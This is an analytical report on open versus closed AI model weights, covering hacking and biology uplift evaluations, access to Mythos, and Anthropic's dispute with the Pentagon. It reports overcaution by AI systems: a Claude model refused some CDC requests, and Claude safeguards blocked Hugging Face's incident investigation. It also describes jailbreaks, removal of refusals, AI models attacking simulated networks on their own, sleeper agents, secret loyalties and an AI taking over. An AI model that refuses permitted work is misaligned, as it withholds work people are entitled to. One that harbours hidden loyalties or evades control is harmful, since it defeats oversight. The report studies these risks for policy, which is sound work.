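|---|---|---|---|
| Score for turning known browser flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | 57% (Mythos Preview) |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target program, out of 41 | not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in an attack on a simulated company network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | not reported | 1 | 7 (best model) |

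The 57% comes from CAISI's earlier assessment, where GLM-5.2 scored 21%, so the first row is only roughly comparable across the columns. But the models rank in the same order in every row with figures.

Kimi K3's one complete attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, matters more than its average. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it initial access. A year earlier, gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The networks were different, so the two results don't measure how much models improved, but OpenAI's reassuring 2025 conclusion about hacking doesn't apply to the open models of 2026.

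DeepSeek's models have improved as well. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but failed to finish any of the company's multi-stage scenarios. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on shorter technical tasks and found it particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

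Testers got different results on whether GLM-5.2 refuses harmful requests, probably because they worded the requests differently. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or sensitive biology tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but CAISI had worded those requests to make their criminal purpose obvious. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in developing attacks on software that CAISI worded without an openly malicious purpose, as an attacker could also do.

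CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards active and did not fine-tune it for hacking. The model refused none of the attack tasks, so removing refusals would have made little difference to its scores on them, but specialised training might have raised those scores. Neither government institute has published the kind of worst-case test on these models that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

For attackers who can't get past the safeguards on closed models, the fair baseline for measuring added risk is the best earlier open model. Kimi K3's release probably added some risk relative to that baseline, because the model got noticeably further into the simulated network than GLM-5.2. How many real attacks this makes possible is unknown. Closed models performed better still, so the release added less risk from attackers who can reliably jailbreak them.

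Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released them under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best available.

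### Whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A terrorist would still have to do the laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Without those filters,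 the closed models are a reasonable stand-in for open models of the same ability.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no instructions, and included irrelevant items in the list of available materials. The three central tasks, out of five, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together they model how someone could build a virus from a known genetic sequence.

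Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three central tasks. With so few successes, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results favoured the AI group slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a higher share of the AI group completed the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may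 have given no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on weapons-relevant biology problems that needed no laboratory. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Comparing this result with the laboratory trial suggests that hands-on work is the bottleneck.

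Bad advice from the models was also part of the problem, along with participants' lack of hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and confirmed that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. They also found that models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. If bad advice was a large part of the obstacle in 2025, repeating the trial with current models could produce quite different results, although lack of manual skill may well still stop most people.

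Some specialists doubt that lack of skill is much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. An attacker also needs to succeed just once, and several people in both of Hong's groups succeeded, including the group without AI. So in the sum at the start of this section, p₀ for this part of the work is well above zero. The same people could not necessarily have made a weapon, since the trial left out obtaining a dangerous pathogen's DNA, producing the pathogen in quantity and releasing it.

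The trials by Hong and by Zhang and Knight compare AI with the internet, so they mainly test whether AI gives people an ability they lacked. They don't measure how much an open model adds to what people can already do with a closed one. Reflection's small trial compares two models, but only on written plans. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Astra, a closed model whose release would matter

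In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike the network that Kimi K3 attacked, Zero Energy was built without a deliberate way in. AISI had spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

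The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and were told only to obtain an administrator's password data from the research department's systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had seen none of this in its earlier simulations.

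AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. That makes the test less realistic for a customer of OpenAI's service but more realistic for someone with a copy of the weights. Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

- The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond.
- Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well inside the simulation.
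- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Because of the setup error, the result is much better evidence of what Astra can do inside a network than of whether it can get in. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI ran the tests without internet access and thinks a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve the results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, although it did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

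Even with these limits, Astra comes closer to meeting the four conditions than any open model described here. It has a dangerous ability. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold, which covers models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. An attack for $168 would also be far cheaper than hiring a team of skilled hackers, so people without those skills would probably gain a lot. However, AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker.

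Publishing the weights would also remove protections that are currently partly effective. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors them more widely. Someone with the weights could remove the refusals, and OpenAI would have no account to restrict or monitor. Kimi K3, which is already available, completed an attack on a much weaker network only once in ten attempts.

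The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open models with comparable abilities to appear during 2027. Keeping Astra's weights closed would therefore delay the risk, perhaps by less than a year.

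### Observed harm and inferred catastrophe

The best-documented severe harm from open models involves images. Casper and colleagues found that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is evidence of actual misuse, and it meets all four conditions. The models can produce the material, many users could not have made it otherwise, users can remove the safeguards, and closed services can block such requests and ban those who make them. The harm builds up over many separate crimes, and it does not show that an open language model will cause a single catastrophe.

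Evidence of misuse in hacking and biology comes disproportionately from closed models, because their developers can see what customers do. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of criminals using language models to write phishing messages and software exploits. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. In one case, the researchers planned to mutate a bird flu virus so it could spread more easily among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone don't prove bad intent.

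Nobody can compile such a list for open models running on private computers, so the known cases, such as the extremist and criminal forum posts in the previous section, are a poor guide to whether the total is large or small. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security company Mindgard jailbroke an open Kimi model and obtained bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. This was a test, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

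AI's role can be unclear even in a real plot. Indian police investigated a doctor and several others who allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to make the poison ricin. According to Digi24, it isn't clear that the answers helped them, and nothing indicates that the tools were open-weight models.

The case that open language models pose a catastrophic risk rests on inference. Researchers measure what a model can do in a test, then estimate who would use it and how much they would achieve with it in the real world. This inference takes fewer steps for hacking, where the model can carry out much of the attack itself, than for biology, where a person must still do the laboratory work.

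### The case against restricting open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. As CBS News reports, they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that a ban was the wrong response. Their main argument was that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses.

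After OpenAI agents recently broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open models instead. Restrictions on dangerous requests can therefore keep victims of an attack from getting help when they most need it.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that a model's safeguards are only one barrier to misuse among several. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can control dangerous orders, banks can block payments, and software makers can repair flaws. If these other barriers work, a model might give excellent advice on a weapon and still add little risk. The essay grants that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. It still concludes that governments should permit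 powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. It would accept independent testing before release and a written explanation of the decision.

The laboratory evidence from biology mostly supports this argument. If regulators had banned open models in 2025 because of their high scores on virology questions, they would have relied on tests that turned out to be poor predictors of what novices could do in a lab. The gpt-oss study also supports the argument, since the model added little to what people could already download.

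The essay, published in August 2025, is weaker on hacking. It relied partly on the judgement that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That may have been fair when models scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks, but it is hard to defend after Astra's results. The essay's rule would still apply, and someone who accepts it could support withholding Astra's weights while opposing a general ban on open models.

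Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter within days. According to CBS News, he thought open weights were at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Both sides have a financial stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and several companies that signed the letter publish open ones or sell the hardware to run them.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit more from equal access depends on how fast each can act. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful attack while a defender must guard against all of them, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers in the short term. A defender with a good model can find a flaw as quickly as an attacker can, but then has to write a patch and get every affected organisation to install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to install patches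 within hours instead of days. Many can't, and an open release gives the attackers who target them the model on the same day as defenders get it.

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. AI Frontiers calls for strong evidence of danger before anyone restricts a release. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If Krueger is right, requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. But a developer cannot undo a mistaken release, whereas it can later publish a model it wrongly withheld. This is a good reason to require less evidence for delaying a model like Astra than for prohibiting open models altogether.

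## How closed deployment can concentrate power

Withholding a model's weights can be a sensible precaution, as with Astra, but it leaves the developer in control of a model that other people may badly need. A few insiders might use the model to seize power. The developer can decide who else may use it, and can charge high prices if customers have no alternative. A government may also gain power over the developer, or the developer over the government. Disputes over access, large price differences and a legal fight between a supplier and a state all occurred in 2025 and 2026. Using AI to take over a country would be by far the worst of these outcomes, but nobody has done it, so the case for that risk relies on argument rather than past examples.

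### Insiders with abilities nobody else has

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could let one person or a very small group seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to obey, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse or report the plan. If AI could do their jobs, the plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

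Closed deployment could concentrate power by giving a few people exclusive access to the most capable models. Only a few organisations can afford to build frontier models, and each has a handful of leaders. Once AI can do most AI research, the leading organisation may improve its models much faster than its rivals can. Its leaders could restrict the newest model to themselves, perhaps on grounds of security, and run huge numbers of copies to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public and break into computers. Few employees would be able to notice, because the copies would be doing the employees' work. If the leaders attempted a coup, they might not have to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops stayed out.

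Davidson and colleagues also describe secret loyalties, in which a developer trains a model to behave normally until it has a chance to serve one person's interests. A chief executive might order AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after. If an army later bought weapons that ran on such a model, the weapons could pass the army's tests and then attack the government. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until a particular signal appears. But hiding a complicated political aim through several generations of models and an army's tests is much harder, and nobody has shown that it is possible.

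A head of state could also replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys one person. This risk depends much less on closed weights, because a government could build a loyal force from a downloaded model.

Some of the argument's premises already hold. For a time in early 2026, only Anthropic had Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities, which shows that a single company can have sole access to a dangerous ability. The later steps are much less certain. OpenAI had Astra by the end of the year, and companies with similar models can help defend against each other. The argument requires one organisation to get so far ahead that no one else can help defend against it, and armies to hand over much of their fighting to AI, neither of which has happened.

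A commenter in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion on the forum LessWrong added that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI with a lot of power and would have few people left to control it. An AI with aims of its own could then take over more easily.

### Who was allowed to use Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to organisations it had selected. Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was necessary because software companies needed time to prepare.

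Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

European governments complained almost immediately. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Even that agency could not test the model, although Britain's AI Security Institute already had. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objected that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks.

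Anthropic soon lost control over who could use its Mythos model. It wanted to give access to several dozen more organisations, but the White House rejected the plan over security concerns, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, which cites Bloomberg. The European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to ask for access. Japan had more success, as the US Treasury Secretary approved access for its three largest banks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *UE walczy o Mythosa. Amerykanie odcięli Europę od cybertarczy AI*. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not call itself autonomous if Washington decided which models it could use.

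Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. At the start of June it gave access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the first EU body to receive it. Within weeks the US government banned foreign people and companies from using Anthropic's newest models. According to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted because officials had learned that users could jailbreak Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic had tried to keep from doing cybersecurity work.

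*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and the security company Dragos kept the early version of Mythos after the ban, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. The European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory". In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access after a delay of about three months.

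Anthropic can exclude organisations on this scale only because the model runs on servers controlled by Anthropic or its approved partners. It is hard to say how much harm the exclusion did. Excluded organisations still benefited when Microsoft or Apple used Mythos to repair widely used software, but they could not use it to check systems they had built themselves, such as a bank's payment software. The European critics object to this exposure to attack and to dependence on Washington, but they don't identify an attack that access would have prevented.

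Anthropic also had a good reason to restrict access. A model that finds flaws this easily would be valuable to criminals, and wider access would have made theft or misuse more likely. But the restriction still left one company, and then one government, to choose whose banks and power stations got help first, and European regulators had no way to appeal.

### Prices and market power

Only the developer and its approved partners can sell access to a closed model, so the developer has a lot of control over the price. If the licence permits, anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, and competition between hosts can push the price down towards the cost of running the model.

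Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech compared the use of open and closed models using data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models. Closed models, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, processed nearly 80% of the text, although open models cost 87% less to run, MIT Sloan reports. Closed models earned about 96% of the revenue, according to ITPro. Open models typically had about 90% of the closed models' performance at release and quickly narrowed the gap.

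Nagle and Yue then estimated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if customers left closed models whenever an open model was both better and cheaper. Extending this result to the whole market, they estimated savings of about $24.8 billion for 2025.

That figure estimates what customers could have saved. At most part of it results from market power in the usual sense, because the customers had an alternative and did not take it. Nagle writes in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models dominate, but not necessarily because they are better. He and Yue suggest that switching costs, loyalty to familiar brands and poor information may explain why customers choose them. Some customers may also have been paying for reliability or support that test scores don't measure. OpenRouter users can change models easily, so they may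 not be typical of large companies with long contracts.

Open-weight models' share of the text handled through OpenRouter has since risen sharply, to 69.1%, according to the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. So companies with closed models cannot count on keeping developers who can switch. But these companies may still get most of the money. If open models were still 87% cheaper, closed models would receive roughly three-quarters of the spending while handling less than a third of the text.

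How far closed deployment concentrates power depends partly on how much people will pay for the best model. Interconnects AI's *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* predicts that they will pay a lot, because small improvements are valuable at work, and that a few closed developers will come to dominate as a few companies dominate cloud computing. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must automate their work but can only rent the tools from a handful of companies. These are forecasts, and the OpenRouter figures show a large price gap and a lot of competition, so customers still have alternatives.

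### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A closed model can also give its supplier some power over a government, though the government has many ways to retaliate. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Claude in March 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

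On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

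Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

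The two sides disagree about how much control Anthropic had over the military's use of Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case for the designation, feared that the company could disable or alter the model during an operation. Judge Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the department's systems, the company cannot change the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. Anthropic's limits on how the model is used exist only in the contract. Claude's weights are not public, but in this arrangement Anthropic has given up most of the control that developers have over models on their own servers.

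Anthropic still trains the next version of Claude. On 25 September, two of three judges at the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon could exclude Claude because the department would need new versions and Anthropic could train restrictions into them. This concern was more plausible because a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably worried that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

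The appeals ruling concerned a 2018 procurement law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but held that the law covers what a supplier does, whatever its reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with sabotage and deception, which are very different from openly enforcing a contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

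A month earlier, Judge Lin in California had ruled the opposite way on the designation under the other law. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but agreed that the department could choose any supplier. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

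On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in force in November.

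Neither side could easily do without the other. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos. After talks had collapsed, the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC. By 20 November, Michael said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". The government had hurt Anthropic but had not come close to ruining it, since the company had just listed its shares at a value of almost $2 trillion.

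The dispute is good evidence that the government and its AI supplier have leverage over each other. It is weaker evidence of abuse by the supplier, since Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop any military operation. Whether one sees the outcome as a concentration of power depends on whether one trusts the company or the government less. A private company was setting limits on an elected government's army, but without such limits the army would be more useful to a leader who wanted the kind of obedient AI force that Davidson and colleagues describe.

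### Whether public weights would help

If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos, neither it nor the White House could have decided which banks could use the model, but criminals could have used it too. Publishing weights to prevent a coup by insiders has the same drawback, since an ability that would let a few people overpower a state is also likely to be dangerous if thousands have it. In the notation used earlier, L(closed) may be above T for such a model, but L(open) probably is as well. The model would then fall under the third claim, that some models pose major risks under any deployment type.

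The second claim applies better when the harm comes from high prices or from dependence on one company for ordinary work. A model that writes invoices and summarises medical records can give its owner a lot of economic power without helping anyone build a weapon. Releasing its weights would let other companies offer it and let a hospital keep its own copy. Whether the economic harm is ever large enough to put L(closed) above T is a matter of judgement. The $24.8 billion that customers could already have saved is not enough evidence to decide it.

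Releasing weights would prevent exclusive access only if the company released its best model soon after training it. A developer could release last year's model and keep a much stronger one for its own staff. Releasing weights would help somewhat with secret loyalties, because outsiders could examine the weights. But they might not find a hidden loyalty, and every copy of the model would then contain it.

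An open-weight model would free the Pentagon from a supplier's conditions. The Pentagon could download the model, remove any refusals and train it for whatever it wanted. The supplier could then no longer act as a check on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would leave only the law and the courts. Public weights would therefore shift power from the supplier to the state.

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that openness alone does not make power in AI less concentrated, because a few large companies still control much of the computing power, data and software tools that large models need. At 8 bits per number, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would fill about 2,800 gigabytes, seven times as much as those of Llama 3.1 405B. A university could rent enough chips to run Kimi K3, but often from Amazon, Google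 or Microsoft, which were also among the first to get access to Mythos.

Public weights spread the use of AI, because many organisations can run an existing model and competition between hosts has kept open models cheap. But they don't give anyone the means to train the next one. AI Frontiers, which favours openness, concedes that if progress depends on ever more computing power, only a few rich companies will be able to build frontier models, and they may stop publishing them. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate that the short-term benefits to a company of making its models more open are less than half the short-term costs. Companies open their models for longer-term reasons, which can change. By 2025 Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future models closed.

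Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of models from the French company Mistral. A European business that adopts Qwen or Kimi to avoid American companies' prices may come to depend on Chinese companies for new versions.

This dependence is milder than the one ENISA discovered in June, because nobody can switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. But the copy will gradually become outdated, and newer models may not be available to download. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November, and the draft Chinese export rule might stop other companies from publishing their best models. Downloaded models may also contain political bias or hidden flaws that users can't easily detect. Artzi's *Open models, narrow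 interests, hard questions* says that Chinese industrial policy probably helps pay for these models, but admits that outsiders can't tell how far the companies act for the state. If state support ended, much of the competition that keeps prices down might end too.

### Sharing power while the weights stay closed

A developer can give several independent organisations access to a model without giving anyone the weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend this to protect against coups, because a group that wants to misuse a model has less of an advantage if parliaments, courts, other companies and researchers can use an equally good one. Britain's early test of Mythos shows that a developer can give such access at least to a foreign government's institute. To be a real limit on power, access would need a contract or treaty that neither the company nor its government could cancel at short notice.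 ENISA had no such protection, and its experience shows how easily access can disappear.

Publishing admission rules would be an easier improvement. If Anthropic had stated its criteria in advance, such as running critical systems and being able to keep the model secure, a rejected European bank could at least have argued that it met them. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, called after the Mythos announcement for agreement on disclosure rules and oversight, but neither such an agreement nor published admission rules would have overruled the White House.

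Davidson and colleagues also want outside auditors to check models for secret loyalties, and want companies to make rules against using AI for a coup and enforce them on their own leaders. A company might log all use of its strongest models in records that executives can't delete, and require several people to approve any use of a version without safeguards. These measures would also help catch accidents during internal use. Auditors need to see the training process as well as the finished model, and be able to report to someone outside the company. Even then, their tests could miss a secret loyalty.

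Governments need limits too. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it would not know if the department broke the contract. Only inspectors, courts or legislators with access to classified systems could check. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which protects the government if one supplier withdraws or has planted something in its model. Hegseth made the same point when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But this doesn't protect the suppliers from the government, because none of them can insist on stricter limits for long if each knows that a competitor will accept any lawful use.

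## What research and defence lose when weights are closed

The second claim covers harm to science as well as concentrated power. Outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows, and can use it to defend their own systems only when its filters don't block their requests. Closed weights clearly rule out some experiments and make others hard to repeat. It is much less clear that keeping a particular model closed does large-scale harm, because researchers can often do similar work on an open-weight model.

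### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates three levels of access for outside testers. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets them fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access shows everything that happens inside the model while it runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as the training data, the source code and the developer's own test results.

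Sending requests is enough for some important work. One success proves that a model can do a task, and a mathematical proof is equally good whichever model wrote it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, accept closed models for both purposes. They also accept them for research on how AI affects people, since closed models are what most people use. They consider closed models unsuitable for most other research, for the reasons in this simplified version of their conclusions:

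| Aim of the study | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Produce an answer that people can check | Enough | Enough |
| Measure a model's performance | Only if its version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from inputs and outputs | Only if the developer also reveals information such as probabilities | Enough |
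| Explain behaviour from internal activity | Not enough | Sometimes enough; some questions also need the training data or code |

A model's word probabilities are useful because its written answer doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. For example, to test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world, researchers can describe a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. They can then compare the probabilities the model gives to "leaves", which would be an odd but possible filling, and "water". Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that lets users see the probability of a word they choose.

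Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) studies smaller models distilled from R1, meaning that they were trained on its outputs. The researchers found patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to habits of reasoning. By adding or subtracting one of these patterns while a model ran, they could make it go back over its steps more often or change how much doubt it expressed. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) describes similar work using activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Neither experiment is possible through a chat window. However, results from distilled models may not hold for the full R1.

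Other research on R1 didn't need the weights. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) studied the reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers, using small samples partly because of the cost of querying the model. The researchers could not compare R1's reasoning with that of OpenAI's o1 because OpenAI did not show o1's reasoning, which it could have done without publishing any weights.

Some researchers need to change a model as well as look inside it. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes an experiment in which small edits to one layer of a model led to unsafe answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Testing how much fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand also requires changing the model. Customers can fine-tune some closed models, but the developers tell them little or nothing about what the process changes, so the results have limited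 scientific value.

### What researchers do with weights

Miller and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also carried out the most detailed survey of how researchers use open models. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. In 258 of these papers, the researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. Many had done so in several ways:

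| Use | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the inside of the model | 27% |
| Compressing it | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continuing its general training | about 8% |
| Combining it with other models | about 8% |
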